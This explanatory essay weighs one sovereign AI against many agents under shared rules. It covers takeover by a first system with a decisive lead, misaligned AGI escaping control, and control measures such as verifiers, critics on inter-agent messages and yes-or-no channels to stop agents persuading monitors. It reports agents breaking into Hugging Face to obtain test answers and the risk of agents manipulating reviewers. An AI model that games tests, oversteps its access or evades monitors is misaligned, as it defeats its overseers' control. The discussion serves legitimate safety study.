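# One sovereign AI or many agents under shared rules: the evidence for polycentric institutions

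## One sovereign AI or rules among many agents

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. Most of it concerns how to train a single system to follow instructions and do no harm. Once AI systems are powerful enough to run large parts of an economy or a state, people could aim either for one system, stronger than any rival, that they trust to rule well, or for many fallible systems under rules that let them restrain one another. The first aim grew out of writing on superintelligence, the second draws on political economy, and they call for different research and laws.

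### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, describes today's agents as a language model inside a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools its software provides, observes the outcome and repeats the process. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no such loop.

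*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk from AI, defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because systems aligned with different people can conflict. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal AI assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Even if both assistants are perfectly loyal, one user will lose the room, though the other might compensate them. Alignment can therefore also mean making the behaviour of a whole population of systems fit what people want from it.

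The philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave that name to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, taxes and territory included. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A sovereign AI is an AI system with an open-ended mandate to act in the world, and the sovereign at issue in this debate is one strong enough to be a singleton. (Governments also use "sovereign AI" for computing infrastructure under national control, which is a different subject.)

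The alternative to one sovereign AI is many agents governed by shared institutions. An institution is a set of rules with ways of monitoring, enforcing and changing them. A speed limit, for example, is a rule, and it forms an institution together with the cameras, fines and courts that enforce it and the legislature that can amend it. A polycentric order consists of many formally independent decision centres that adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Scholars first used the idea for American metropolitan regions, where neighbouring jurisdictions compete, sign contracts and sometimes take their conflicts to a central body. A polycentric order can therefore have a centre, as long as the centre does not decide everything. Elinor Ostrom later studied shared resources that their users govern without a ruler.

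### Systems, owners and rule-makers

Arguments about one AI or many tend to conflate three numbers: how many AI systems exist, how many people or organisations own them, and how many authorities make the rules they work under. These numbers can easily differ. One bank might own ten thousand agents, while a group of governments might jointly control a single very large model. When sellers use pricing software to compete on one online marketplace, there are many systems and many owners, but the marketplace's operator sets the rules for all of them.

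*ARCHES* has a notation for the first two counts, with humans always named first. "Single/multi" delegation means one human stakeholder handing tasks to several AI systems, and "multi/single" means several stakeholders sharing one system. The other two combinations are "single/single" and "multi/multi". The notation doesn't cover the number of rule-makers, which Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends on. A singleton, he writes, "need not be monolithic". It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A planet with a billion AI agents and a billion owners would therefore be a singleton if one agency had authority over them all. There would be no singleton if every government ran a copy of the same model under its own law and none could overrule the rest.

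Even the number of systems is hard to determine. Reid and colleagues treat every running instance of an agent as a distinct entity, because each has its own context and acts on what it finds there. But they also warn that one flaw in a shared specification can appear identically in every instance. A thousand copies may be a thousand agents when they bid against each other, but much closer to one agent when they all make the same mistake. The latter is called correlated failure, which means that several agents or monitors fail together because they share a model, training data or design. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that separate agents can also form a group that acts as a coherent entity, much as people form a corporation, and that the group may be able to do things none of its members can.

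*ARCHES* argues that an arrangement with one stakeholder and one powerful system tends to break up, a claim it calls the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders want a share in controlling the system. Its creators start to disagree about how to use it, which they may never have settled because they were not sure it would work. They also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and other research groups have strong reasons to build their own once they see what is possible. Because the thesis rests on incentives, it would fail if the first system were strong enough to stop imitators and its controllers were willing to let it. Still, anyone who aims for a single system needs a plan for keeping it the only one.

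### A game for four players

The standard reason many agents need rules, even if each behaves well, is the collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. A small game shows how this happens.

Four players hold 10 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many tokens to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. Since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4, a player who contributes *c* tokens ends with

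10 − *c* + 0.4 × (the total that all four contribute).

| Who contributes all 10 tokens | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 64 | 16 | – |
| Three | 48 | 12 | 22 |
| One | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 10 |

A player who puts a token in the pot gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the other players do. The group as a whole gains 0.6 from the same token. So a player who cares only about its own total gives nothing, and if all four reason this way, they finish with 10 each when they could have had 16. A player who keeps its tokens while the other three give all theirs is free-riding, because it benefits from their contributions without making any, and it finishes with 22.

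Cooperation in the game can fail even if nobody is malicious or confused. Suppose four AI agents play, each for a different principal who wants as many tokens as possible. In a single round, an agent serves its principal best by contributing nothing. Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not help, and may make things worse, since a sloppier agent might have contributed by accident.

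One remedy is to give all 40 tokens to a single decision-maker, who faces no dilemma because 64 is more than 40. Bostrom holds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. But the arithmetic does not determine how the 64 tokens are divided, so the decision-maker may not pay out four equal shares.

The other remedy is a rule that fines players for keeping their tokens. If the fine for keeping all of them is 7, the lone free-rider ends with 15, less than the 16 it would get by contributing. Any fine above 0.6 per token withheld has the same effect. But someone still has to find out who held back and collect the fine, and this enforcement is another contribution game, because whoever does the work bears the burden while everyone benefits.

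Repeated play can also deter cheating without a fine. Suppose the same players meet repeatedly, and all stop contributing for good once anyone cheats. A player who cheats gains 6 tokens in that round (22 instead of 16) and loses 6 in every later round (10 instead of 16). Cheating then gains nothing on average as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half. This works only if the players expect to meet again, notice the cheating, and cannot leave to start afresh with a new group.

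*Virtual Agent Economies* discusses how far a market of AI agents should be sealed off from the human economy, so that a crash in one does not spread to the other. Many people's choices together determine how porous that boundary is, and no single actor controls it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that changing it requires solving a collective-action problem, and that otherwise the boundary will become highly porous without anyone having chosen that outcome.

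### Where agents work in late 2026

Reid and colleagues give the best account of current practice. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets the goals and permissions of every agent in the system and can stop any of them. The Australian telecommunications company Telstra, for instance, has run a trial in which agents detect an unplanned outage in its network and move critical applications to healthy hardware. This kind of authority resembles a sovereign's but has a much narrower reach. Telstra is one company among many and answers to courts and regulators.

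Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. An agreement binds the organisations, and their agents communicate through common infrastructure (message formats, identity checks, shared records). Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national systems of air traffic control and is routine because an international body has set a common framework. The participants may write the rules together, or a single mediator may set them. On Amazon's marketplace, which Amazon governs, large retailers already use automated systems that change their prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. In much of this tier, however, agents still deal with people rather than with other agents. For example, agents from the software firm Pactum negotiate on Walmart's behalf with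 suppliers who are, for now, represented by people.

In open environments, no central authority governs the agents that meet. OpenClaw, a free framework for building personal agents, appeared in January 2026. Its agents could check in to flights and navigate customer-service systems on the open web, where no register listed the parties they might deal with. An organisation that sends an agent into this setting can restrict it so tightly that a hostile stranger can do little with it, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards for matters such as identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call the second option polycentric governance. Their usage is narrower than the older one, which would also include a federation of independent organisations with common rules.

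Some of the infrastructure for shared rules among agents already exists. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets a merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase see that an agent, not the cardholder, made it. Agents are also building some of the tools they use. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on the tools that public servers offer to agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

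The boundaries between tiers are easy to cross by mistake. A company may believe that its support agent falls under singular governance because it talks only to customers. But once a customer sends their own agent, the system includes a part that the company does not control.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Most used them to help staff with work that a person could review, or confined them to narrow tasks such as reading submitted documents. AI developers were running much larger groups. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in what MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes as a 1,200-agent operation. Three tiers drawn from ordinary business may therefore understate how much agents already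 interact with one another.

### What is in dispute

Both sides think the conduct of individual models matters. For those who would build a sovereign AI, everything depends on the character of one system. Those who favour rules among many agents also care about each agent's conduct. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues criticise most alignment methods for assuming a single powerful system, and they propose markets with identity checks, taxes on harm to others and automatic halts. They still require every agent in the market to be individually aligned. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats alignment as a property of the whole system and presents its approach as a complement to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for both aligned agents and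 well-designed institutions. It also warns that rules that make a group of agents more capable do not ensure that the group serves good ends, a point that advocates of institutions sometimes omit.

The two approaches have different aims, given that training will probably leave some faults in AI systems. A sovereign AI would hold power that nobody could take back, so building one means betting that people can make a single system good enough to hold it. Bostrom, who thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Those who would rely on rules among many agents expect faults to persist, but bet that institutions can stop any one fault from deciding the outcome. Each agent then needs to be only good enough for the rules to constrain it, but more depends on the rules themselves because, as Reid and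 colleagues conclude, agents that are safe individually do not necessarily make a safe system.

In some forms, a sovereign AI and an order of many centres might look the same from day to day. An order of many centres may keep a central backstop, an authority with narrow powers that acts when the lower centres cannot settle or enforce something. Bostrom allows for a superintelligent singleton that guarantees security, enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. The backstop and the singleton differ in who can remove them. A singleton can put down any challenge to its supremacy, so its subjects have a say in its decisions only as long as it allows them one. A backstop lacks that power if the lower centres can overrule or dismantle it.

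## The case for a single aligned sovereign

People who favour a sovereign AI know that nobody could remove it. They accept this because they expect a world with no final authority to turn out worse, and because many of them think one system will become sovereign anyway. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing the two futures, the general view has been that a world of many AIs is even worse for alignment than a singleton.

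### What the sovereign would be and what it would want

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, distinguishes several forms that a very capable AI could take. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts without waiting for commands. Each could more or less imitate the others, so they hardly differ in what they could ultimately do, but they leave people with different amounts of control. A genie may be no safer than a sovereign, because its safety depends partly on who gives the commands. Bostrom counts dependence on a single human among the reasons why the safest form is not obvious.

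If nobody commands the sovereign, its own goals have to be good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to choose them. He rejected writing a list of moral principles into the machine because the list would leave things out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them perfectly might keep people from harm by restricting their liberty, because liberty was not on the list.

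Yudkowsky would instead have the AI work out what people would want if they understood their situation better. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to get the diamond. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's.

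Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure. If humanity's extrapolated wish were for a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all, the system would replace itself or shut down. He wrote that he might scrap the proposal within a year. He also thought that choosing a goal was easier than designing a goal framework that would not wipe out humanity by default.

### Competition and broken promises

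One argument for a singleton is that competition tends to eliminate whatever slows growth, including good values, unless one authority covers all the competitors. On this view, agents that sacrifice something people value in order to grow faster will gain ground on agents that don't. No competitor can stop this alone, because holding back only gives its share to the others.

If two AI-run companies of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on public parks, the second grows by only 9% a year. After 100 years it owns 29% of their combined capital, and after 500 years about 1%. If the companies earned 10% a month instead, the fall to 1% would take less than 42 years. Charging both companies a tenth of their earnings for parks would remove the disadvantage, but only if no company could escape the charge. For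 Bostrom, one attraction of a singleton (a single decision-making authority at the highest level) is that it could deliberately change which traits lead to growth.

The argument is weakest where it moves from losing share to losing the parks, because the second company is still growing and spends more on parks every year. Competition destroys the parks only if both companies need something scarce, such as land or electricity, and the richer one can outbid the other for it or seize it. Bostrom says only that there is no firm reason to think evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions, which is a much weaker claim than that they will push in bad ones.

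A second argument is that a singleton could enforce agreements that each party would gain by breaking, such as a promise to contribute in the four-player game. It could punish any breach, whereas rivals with no authority above them often cannot secure such agreements. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a race to colonise space. In a model of the space race by the economist Robin Hanson, the competitors would use up the resources they were racing for. Bostrom adds that a singleton created before some decisive technology arrives could share the technology's benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever gets the technology first.

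Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can keep some promises without an enforcer, so this argument is strongest where a single betrayal would end all future dealings. A singleton can enforce everyone else's promises, but nobody can enforce the singleton's, so its subjects must rely on its goals.

### Technologies that leave no room for a mistake

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, suppose physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it, and they could hardly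 have confiscated all the glass and metal.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition.
2. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.
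3. Secrecy, deterrence, control of materials and attempts to change people's motives each fail against some of the possible technologies.
4. The only general protection is therefore extremely effective preventive policing combined with strong global governance.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

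The protection has to be nearly perfect because so many people might use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, that would be over 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, at least eight would still succeed.

To show what sufficient policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. But policing citizens would not restrain a state that stood to gain by striking first, and one state that refused to watch its people could endanger all the others, so both cases call for an authority above states.

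The argument depends on its first premise, which Bostrom regards as an open question. He says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn holds no black ball. He also says almost nothing in the paper about the dangers of strong world government, which he considers well known. Even if he is right about the urn, a period of vulnerability can end once protective technology becomes affordable, so the emergency powers might not need to be permanent. The argument also supports strong world government in general, and human officials could run such a government.

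### The first system with a decisive lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and could then form a singleton. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not have humane goals. If all this is right, the first system's values will determine the future, and people who care about the future should work on those values. This is a reason for people who expect a singleton to work on its values, but it is not a reason to want one.

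The main dispute is over how large and sudden the lead would be. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on this question. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated there that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that the team would not need to match the whole economy if it could defeat the main armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought it much more likely that others would confiscate the team's assets. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

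In a recent version of the argument, the sovereign is the project that builds the AI rather than the AI itself. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. This could happen if AGI set off a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They present this as one possibility among several, alongside a takeover by misaligned AI and a coordinated global response. They recommend preparing for it by having a coalition of democracies govern the project.

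### How much a singleton would run

A singleton might allocate every resource and settle every dispute, or it might step in only to prevent a catastrophe or a war, like the almost undetectable one that Bostrom allows for. People in Grace's discussion considered an AI that would only block catastrophes, and one compared it to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "global AI Nanny".

The arguments for a singleton support mandates of very different sizes. To prevent misuse of a black-ball technology, a singleton would need to intervene only against people or states about to use it. To secure promises, it would need to enforce agreements. The competition argument requires the broadest mandate, because the singleton would have to control which activities are profitable throughout the economy for as long as anyone competes in it.

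Even a narrow mandate requires enormous power. To block a secret project to build a dangerous AI, an AI nanny must be able to find the project and remain stronger than anything it produces. One participant in Grace's discussion expected the nanny to sabotage such projects or contain the resulting AI, and thought it could do so without attacking people. Similarly, in Bostrom's example, everyone wears a camera around their neck, even though the government's only task might be preventing mass murder.

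Yudkowsky also hoped for restraint. He suggested a set of background rules small enough for people to learn, and thought the system should need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. But in the same essay he took both ideas out of the starting design. He reasoned that the background rules were guesses and that people might find them hard to remove once they were built in. His final version therefore sets no limits on the mandate in advance, and the AI restrains itself only if it concludes that humanity would want it to.

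### Errors that nobody outside can correct

The main objection to a singleton is that nobody outside it could correct an error in its values. Bostrom notes that when a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, and some of its people may leave. Technology arrives from abroad, and more successful societies provide a model for reformers. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because there are no other societies, and good enough surveillance might let it last for ever. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", which a pernicious ideology or special interest could capture.

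One reply is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky's essay contains an early form of the idea. If people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be too chaotic to act on, the young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This assumes that the AI can tell when something is wrong. *Superintelligence 15* describes the difficulty with an AI that previews its plans for human approval. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the AI has to point out whatever people might object to. An AI that misunderstands their values, and doesn't know how, can't tell what to point out. Corrigibility also makes whoever holds the off switch the real sovereign, provided they can always overrule the AI. If they can't, the safeguard lasts only until the AI is strong enough to do without them.

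Yudkowsky also expected the mature system to correct itself. "If we scream, the rules change," he wrote, and if the AI predicted that people would object later, it would change the rules in advance. But a system that extrapolated people's wishes badly would presumably also be bad at predicting their objections.

A minimal mandate would reduce how many values the designers have to get right. It would also leave room for the variety of societies that Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately preserve, so one region's mistakes need not affect everyone. This reply depends on the singleton never turning its power to other purposes. A singleton run by people, such as a democratic world republic, would not require anyone to specify human values in a machine. But it would depend on those in charge continuing to let the rest of humanity vote them out, even when they control surveillance and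 force that no opposition can match.

Defenders of a singleton can also answer that many AIs might fail more often than one. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AGI or many would be safer, starts by assuming that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single AGI then gives a 10% chance of a good ruler. With ten AGIs and independent chances, the chance that at least one is aligned rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten are aligned is one in ten billion. More systems therefore help if one good AGI can protect people from nine bad ones, and hurt if one bad AGI can ruin things for everybody. If the AGIs tended to fail together, extra systems would add much less protection.

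### Who holds the view now

Many people still expect a single dominant centre. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for giving the alternative more attention, says that most plausible scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years lean heavily towards one. In the optimistic scenarios, AI companies work closely with a government or come under its ownership, and in the pessimistic ones an AGI escapes control. However, recent proposals for a single project generally put people in charge and do not aim to build an AI with Yudkowsky's open-ended mandate.

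The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines how to make AGI development safer if the US government takes direct control of it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), wants an international project to have at least a short monopoly. This would let it ban especially dangerous uses of AI and slow down during an intelligence explosion, when he thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. He also wants no single country to control superintelligence, because of the risk of world dictatorship.

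These aims are hard to combine with political feasibility, which MacAskill ranks first. The main plan in the *Forethought series* on international projects is modelled on Intelsat, the international venture that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would make the day-to-day decisions, and other countries would have meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions. That makes American agreement more likely, but it gives the United States much of the control that MacAskill wants no single country to have. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, describes the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal path.

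Bostrom has moved towards a more commercial arrangement. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he describes one or more companies that would develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to investors around the world. He suggests that people who favour this model should resist nationalisation. The version with several companies would not need a singleton.

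## The case for rules among many agents

If no single AI is to rule, something else has to stop powerful agents from harming people and one another. Advocates of shared rules point to property, contracts, courts and markets, which already do this among people who don't trust each other.

### Markets for software

The idea is older than language models. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs should buy and sell computing resources from one another. Machine owners would charge for storage and processor time. Each program would pass its costs on to the program it served, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, and the final user would pay for everything. A companion paper gives algorithms for auctioning processor time and storage.

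The main argument for rules among many agents comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices let people use knowledge that no planner could gather in one place. Suppose a translation program earns 5 cents a page and spends 3 cents on processor time. If an urgent job elsewhere raises the cost of that processor time to 6 cents, the translation program stops and the urgent job gets the machine. The program needs no information about the other job, because it only compares the price of what it sells with the price of what it uses. A central scheduler would need information about how much every job mattered, which in a large network is spread across thousands of programmers.

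Miller and Drexler wanted some central direction alongside trade, because trade requires someone to advertise, negotiate and keep accounts. Human firms direct their staff for the same reason, instead of bargaining with them over each task. Miller and Drexler expected computing to consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They also noted that a computer system can make it impossible for one program to tamper with another's contents, whereas a legal system can only penalise a violation.

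The argument from scattered knowledge is somewhat weaker against a sovereign AI, which could read far more records than any planning ministry Hayek had in mind. Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth, and that one coordinator could in principle deal with every participant directly. But the agents it had to coordinate would also be growing in number and speed. Some relevant knowledge, such as what a person would give up to get something else, often doesn't exist until the person has to choose.

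### Agreement on conduct

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values than about whether the robots respect property and settle disputes under a law that both sides accept. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to. People would look for low prices, company they liked and safety from theft, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values.

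Agents can agree on conduct more easily than on values. Two agents whose owners hold opposite religious views can still keep a contract for cleaning an office. A sovereign with an open-ended mandate would have to weigh those views against each other, as Yudkowsky's procedure does. Hanson's follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, grants that values matter somewhat but treats people's obsession with them as a distraction. It recommends mixing people and machines so that alliances cut across the two groups, and using similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between them.

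Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that the law could restrain even machines much stronger than people. Some people are already many times more powerful than others, yet they keep the law because they fear what would follow if they broke the peace. A group that heard of a plan to rob it would retaliate, suggest other victims and perhaps resist, and everyone who dealt with the group would suffer too. Hanson therefore sees no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate retirees.

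He adds that the robots must stay well integrated into society, gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect the law at every step. These conditions rule out the sudden lead that defenders of a singleton expect. The comparison with retirees is also weaker than it looks, because retirees can vote and many have children who love them. If affection is much of what protects retirees, machines without it might find people with property and no power an easy target, provided the machines could agree on how to rob them without turning on one another.

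### Many services, many owners

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that superintelligent abilities could come from a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new services. He also argued that a system of very intelligent agents need not amount to a single agent, contrary to a common assumption. Agents can compete for a job or criticise each other's plans, and a customer who distrusts one agent can consult its rival. A system that only performs a fixed function, such as translating whatever text it receives, cannot negotiate and so cannot adapt its behaviour to join a conspiracy.

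Rivalry of this kind makes checking possible. Engineers already seek competing proposals, independent reviews and mock attacks, and Drexler thinks these methods would still work on superintelligent systems if those systems stayed diverse. He doesn't think they remove the danger, because the same AI services could help someone build a dangerous unified agent or could drift into unintended agent-like behaviour. He also expects somebody to build AGI unless others prevent it.

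Drexler pictured specialists, but a single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Tomašev and colleagues give cost as a reason for variety, and that reason still holds. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and software routes each job to a suitable agent. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of such agents. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends, so the group can do what no member can do alone. One good agent can now do all four jobs, so cost and ownership support the patchwork hypothesis better than gaps in ability do.

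Krier, an AI governance specialist who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* with Tomašev, begins *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* (2026) with ownership. Training capable agents will get cheaper, so more people will do it. Some will make mistakes, some will be reckless and some will build malicious agents on purpose. A laboratory that solved alignment for its own models would still share the world with everyone else's. This is a strong reason to want rules now, but it doesn't guarantee that there will always be many owners. According to the sovereign case, one of them will pull ahead.

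### Containing faults and changing rules

Krier's "sand god" is the single all-powerful AI of older safety writing, in which one alignment error could ruin everything. The alternative is to divide work among agents and restrict what passes between them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information about the tests they were taking. Krier would add a verifier that accepts an answer only if the record of the agent's actions shows that the agent reached it by the intended route, so a stolen answer would get no credit. The verifier would not block the break-in itself, so the agents would also need tight limits on where they could connect. Krier concedes that such checks catch blunt cheating better than subtle cheating.

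Agents must communicate to conspire, and designers can restrict that communication. They might route any message between two agents through a randomly chosen critic that cannot reply to either of them. They can also replace an agent with a copy or feed it invented inputs, so that it cannot distinguish a test from a real task. Punishment deters cheating when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. A fine of 50 deters cheating that gains 10 once the chance of detection passes one in five, and an operator who logs every message can raise the chance well above that.

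To persuade its monitors, an agent needs a channel that can carry an argument, and designers can build one that carries only a yes or a no. Krier compares the objection that a clever enough agent would persuade its monitors to thinking that a fast enough car can ignore a speed bump. A yes-or-no channel also carries little useful work, so this defence suits routine tasks better than open-ended research.

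Rules are also faster to change than models. To remove a bad habit from a model, developers must retrain it, with little insight into how the training affects its other behaviour. An operator can add a checker, tighten a permission or raise the audit rate about as quickly as it makes any other software change. But this assumes that one organisation controls all the agents and that the agents cannot leave for a competitor with laxer rules. Rival firms in the same market may well take longer to agree on an audit rule than a laboratory takes to retrain a model.

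Krier calls model alignment "necessary, but arguably insufficient" and admits that the rules can also go wrong. Agents may learn to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, much as human institutions decay.

### How a sandbox economy would work

Tomašev and colleagues have set out a detailed design for rules that cover many owners. Their design is for a sandbox economy, a market for AI agents in which the market's operators control every connection to the outside world. In such a market, a pension fund's agent could hire another agent to analyse a company.

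1. The analyst's owner proves its legal identity and enters the agent in a central directory, under a cryptographic identifier that nobody can forge. Any agents that the analyst helps to create are tied to a legal owner in the same way. Before trading, the analyst needs certificates of its resistance to attack, and authorised overseers must have a reliable way to stop it.
2. The owner registers the agent's role as "data analyst". The market's software then opens the databases and tools that an analyst needs, and keeps the rest shut.
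3. The two agents agree on a price, a limit on computing power and a list of forbidden data. They write these into a smart contract, a program that carries out its terms automatically. For a high-stakes job, the analyst also places a deposit in a neutral account.
4. While it works, the analyst pays for the harm it does to others. If it fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, for example, it makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so it pays a high fee. A tiny charge on each interaction discourages spam.
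5. A contract program cannot tell whether an analysis is any good, so an AI judge from an independent body compares the report with the terms. A pass releases the payment, and a failure blocks it and alerts the overseers. If they find malice or negligence, the analyst's deposit goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. The market can also freeze the agent's assets and revoke its identity.
6. Every transaction and decision goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes. Auditors can trace a harm back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it.
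7. Circuit breakers watch for warning signs, such as a jump in the rate of transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. They start by slowing particular agents or raising their charges. In an emergency they pause all non-essential activity until someone has found the cause.
8. The report leaves the sandbox through a monitored gate, and a person approves any consequential action that follows from it.

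The last step, moving the market's results into the real economy, is the hardest. The market is worth having only if its results get there, but any channel that carries them there can also carry harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They admit that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the human reviewers, and propose starting with prototypes for narrow uses.

Careful agents could also lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and money. The proposed answer is a safety certificate that would let careful agents charge more, but buyers will pay extra only if they bear some of the loss when a careless agent does damage. Whether they do depends on liability law, which is set outside the market.

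### Judging the institution

A market like this could work badly even if every agent in it passed its individual tests. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, therefore proposes that researchers evaluate the "model-in-institution", varying the rules, the mix of agents and the shared resource as well as the model. It focuses on sanctions but denies that agent societies simply need more punishment. It distinguishes sanctions from the functions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. If a faulty AI judge takes an honest agent's deposit, for instance, the agent's owner needs to learn why and have some way back into the market.

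*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by the social scientist Petter Törnberg, describes in more detail what a good institution would contain. Its seven principles draw on studies of human institutions, including Ostrom's. Its running example is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents.

| Principle | In the journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users contribute to what they share | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Agents write shallow reviews for credit |
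| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their role through recorded performance, and authors can appeal | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Different functions stay separate | One assessment covers a paper's soundness, another its importance | The two may coordinate poorly |
| Judgements stay independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, model families | Different agents may still share errors |
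| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn rewards, and corrections carry through to later work | Pointless challenges swamp useful ones |
| People direct, agents choose the means | Human-governed bodies set research priorities | Agents chase whatever the targets measure |
| Institutions learn | Researchers compare matched groups of agents under different rules | Rules that work alone may fail in combination |

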